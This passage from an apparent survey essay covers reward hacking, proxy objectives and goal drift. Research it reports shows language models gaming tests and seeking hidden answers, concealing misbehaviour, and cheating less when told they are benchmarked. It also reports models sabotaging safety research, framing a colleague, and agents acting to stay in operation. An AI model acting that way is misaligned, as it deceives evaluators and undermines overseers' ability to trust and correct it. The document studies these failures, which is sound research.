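The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The two-room proxy does not reverse the owner's preference between any two fixed choices of rooms. But the last row, which is not in the original example, shows that if the robot can also act at random, a small random change can turn a tie into a reversal. The two-room proxy gives this randomized policy a score of 1.1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen a score of 1, although the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen by 2 to 1.1.

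Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score. In the first case the proxy is no real simplification of the goal, and in the second it gives the agent nothing to pursue. The result still holds when only policies that come close to the best possible score are considered. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies.

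The theorem covers finite environments and Markov rewards, and its standard is very strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that it is too strict to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues accept much of this criticism. A policy that would solve climate change might score badly on a proxy for washing dishes, but this does no harm, because a robot learning to wash dishes would never find that policy. A hackable proxy can therefore work well in practice, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will. The lack of a guarantee matters most when the true goal is broad, because a reward for a narrow task such as cleaning is always a hackable proxy for everything the robot's owner cares about.

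### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that mentions only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy mentions. The main condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one of the missing attributes must also be able to fall far enough.

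Suppose a robot has ten hours a week to maintain itself and starts by spending two on its limbs and eight on its memory. Each part's condition scores zero at one hour a week, gains a point each time the hours double, and loses a point each time they halve. The robot's builders care about the sum of the two scores, but the proxy measures only the limbs.

At first, the sum is 1 + 3 = 4. As the robot moves hours from its memory to its limbs, the sum rises to about 4.6 at an even split, so the builders may conclude that the proxy is working. With eight hours on the limbs, the sum is back at 4. With 9.9 hours it is about 0, and with 9.99 hours it is about −3.3. The proxy rises throughout. The robot takes hours from its memory because they are useful elsewhere, not because it prefers to lose its memory.

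The result depends on this competition for resources, and would not hold if the robot could look after its limbs without neglecting anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can help if the robot keeps everything the proxy omits at its present level. They admit that this is hard when the list of omissions is long and unknown.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. The builders could reward limb care until the hours were nearly even and then reconsider what to reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each stage brings an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated. The robot must also not interfere with the updates, which is the problem that Soares and colleagues, Hudson and others tried to solve.

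### From early experiments to current models

In some early experiments with learned reward models, which estimate what people would approve of, the true reward followed the same pattern, rising at first and then suddenly collapsing while the proxy kept rising. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five.

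The CoinRun agent that went right instead of getting the coin is an example of a different kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation. A better reward for reaching the coin would not have helped, because the fault was in the range of situations the agent trained on.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues could still write that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. It has since become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, including attempts to obtain hidden tests and answers. The result depended on how METR treated this cheating:

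- Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation. METR also saw attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might only have become better at avoiding detection.

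Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether such behaviour persists on unseen problems when cheating cannot succeed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training environments that leak answers. On this account, the models are repeating what worked before, much as an animal keeps a taste for sweetness that its ancestors' environment favoured. But the models could not know that the search would fail, so a system that deliberately looked for the easiest reward might have done the same.

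### Why cheating rates disagree

Published cheating rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives later figures from the security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% to 78% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

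Much of this variation comes from the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, 11% in CheatBench and about 30% in a benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which compares models on 21 games with four kinds of loophole, finds that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another. Some loopholes are easier to find than others, so a model with a low rate may be honest or may have missed the loopholes.

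A low rate may also mean that the model behaves differently in tests. In one environment, peralice added a line telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, the behaviour that a developer approves of in testing is itself a proxy for how the model will behave afterwards.

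The theory suggests that developers could reduce hacking by limiting how far training can change a model, but this may also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without any limit exploited the grader 49.8% of the time. A strong penalty for departing from the original model reduced the cheating, but it also left accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper reports that its own method reduces cheating while keeping the gain in accuracy.

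### Whether learning to cheat changes other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test may also cheat on others. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also finds that learned reward hacking carries over to unfamiliar domains.

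Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it by training a model to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also occurs after reinforcement learning. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

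Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They trained the models on coding problems with three deliberate loopholes, and compared them with models trained the same way without the loopholes. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the effects beyond cheating were inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, but its rate was 65% on a test where it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for misconduct, and only 2.5% to 5.5% on three other tests. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned.

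*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more consistent effect in a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass them. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to the scores of models that had not learned to cheat. Rewarding the same actions can therefore produce different dispositions. This fits a central idea of shard theory, that reward strengthens whatever led to an action. But Jose and Stastny point out that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in their own models.

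Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not undo an association between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

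This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach a system its values early and then leave it to learn. The model's statements suggested that the early teaching had worked, but further training had the opposite of the intended effect. The experiment covers only one model and one training environment, and Jose and Stastny accept that a larger or better-chosen set of documents might work.

### Goals that drift during a long task

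Developers usually give a language-model agent a written goal at the start of a task, but the agent's behaviour can drift from that goal even without further training. *Technical Report* (2025) studies this goal drift by comparing an agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline after the agent has encountered competing goals or pursued a different goal as a means to its own. The study follows agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when the environment pressured them to change course.

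More recent models resist direct pressure better, but they can continue drift that another agent began. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund by trading stocks. Recent models generally kept to this goal under pressure. When the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, however, they often continued in the same direction instead of correcting it.

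An agent could drift in this way without any change in what it learned in training. Its next action depends on all the text it is given, and the written instruction becomes a smaller part of that text as the record of later events grows. This drift is neither refinement nor a deliberate change of goal, because the agent does not use any standard to compare the new direction with the old one. It also makes these agents very different from the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which would protect its goal.

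### Acting to stay in operation

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world with energy sources, without explicitly giving them the goal of surviving. All the models still acted in ways that resembled the survival behaviour of living things. Some put their own survival first. Others gave up resources for the good of the group, or tried to reproduce even though this left them worse off.

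The paper attributes this to imitation. People write constantly about decisions, resources and other people, and their writing reflects survival heuristics that evolution gave them. A model that learns to predict this writing may learn the heuristics too. It would then have inherited something like an evolved proxy, even though models were not themselves selected for survival.

The other explanation is that survival helps the agent do whatever task it has. This reasoning underlies Omohundro's drives and the example of the pebble collector that avoids cliffs. As Skalse and colleagues note, Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power for most rewards in most finite environments of a standard kind.

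Imitation seems the better explanation for the agents in the simulation, since reproducing to one's own detriment is hard to explain as a means to a task. It is also a very flexible explanation, because human writing contains both people who cling to life and people who sacrifice it. A third possibility is that a model might infer that the experimenters wanted it to survive, because a world with energy and reproduction looks like a game about survival.

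A better test would vary whether staying in operation helped with the task. If an agent still protected itself when a replacement would finish the task equally well, that would be evidence for imitation, and if it stopped, that would be evidence that it had treated survival as a means to finishing the task. Both explanations could be true if the model learned from human text that people who want to finish something try to stay alive.

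### What applies to universal agents

The theorem about unhackable proxies applies beyond the finite environments for which Skalse and colleagues proved it. One step of their argument concerns policies that may depend on the past, as a universal agent's do. Suppose a proxy and a goal never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. An agent can get any expected score in between by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two policies.

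Suppose a third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst) according to the proxy, but as good as an 80% chance according to the goal. A 70% chance would then be better than this policy according to the proxy and worse according to the goal, which is a reversal. To avoid reversals, the proxy and the goal must match every policy to the same chance, and so rank all policies alike. This holds for any utility functions over histories, provided that there are best and worst policies.

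A universal agent is also better able to reach the harmful extreme. A limited robot might stop at spending eight hours on its limbs and two on its memory because it could not find a way to improve its limbs further. AIXI would find the best policy by its objective, given what it knew, and whether that policy was good for anybody would depend on the objective.

Even with the right objective, an agent can choose badly if its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two models as exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that this is practically unavoidable when the agent has a large enough range of policies. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping the harm from such reversals below a chosen amount. These results cover finite environments, but they suggest a risk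 for Hibbard's agent, which judges every plan by the single model it considers most probable. AIXI uses a mixture of many models, but early on this mixture can be badly wrong too.

Goal misgeneralisation cannot happen to standard AIXI, because its objective is the reward itself. It can happen to an agent that learns its goal, such as a value learner or Potapov and Rodionov's agent, if two candidate goals fit all the evidence. More computing power would let such an agent find both candidates, as the ACE algorithm did in CoinRun, but would not let it determine which was right.

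The behaviour of language models is weaker evidence about universal agents. These models have limited computing power, and researchers disagree about whether they maximise anything. Uneven cheating across tests suggests a collection of learned habits, but an imperfect reward maximiser would also cheat unevenly if it could not find every loophole. Goal drift does not occur in AIXI, which applies the same objective to its complete history in every cycle. AIXI also would not acquire a wish to survive from human writing, which it would use only to predict its percepts. If language models protect themselves by imitating people, their behaviour therefore does not support the claim that a fixed reward is enough to make an agent preserve itself. It would support that claim only if they protected themselves because they had worked out that their tasks required it.
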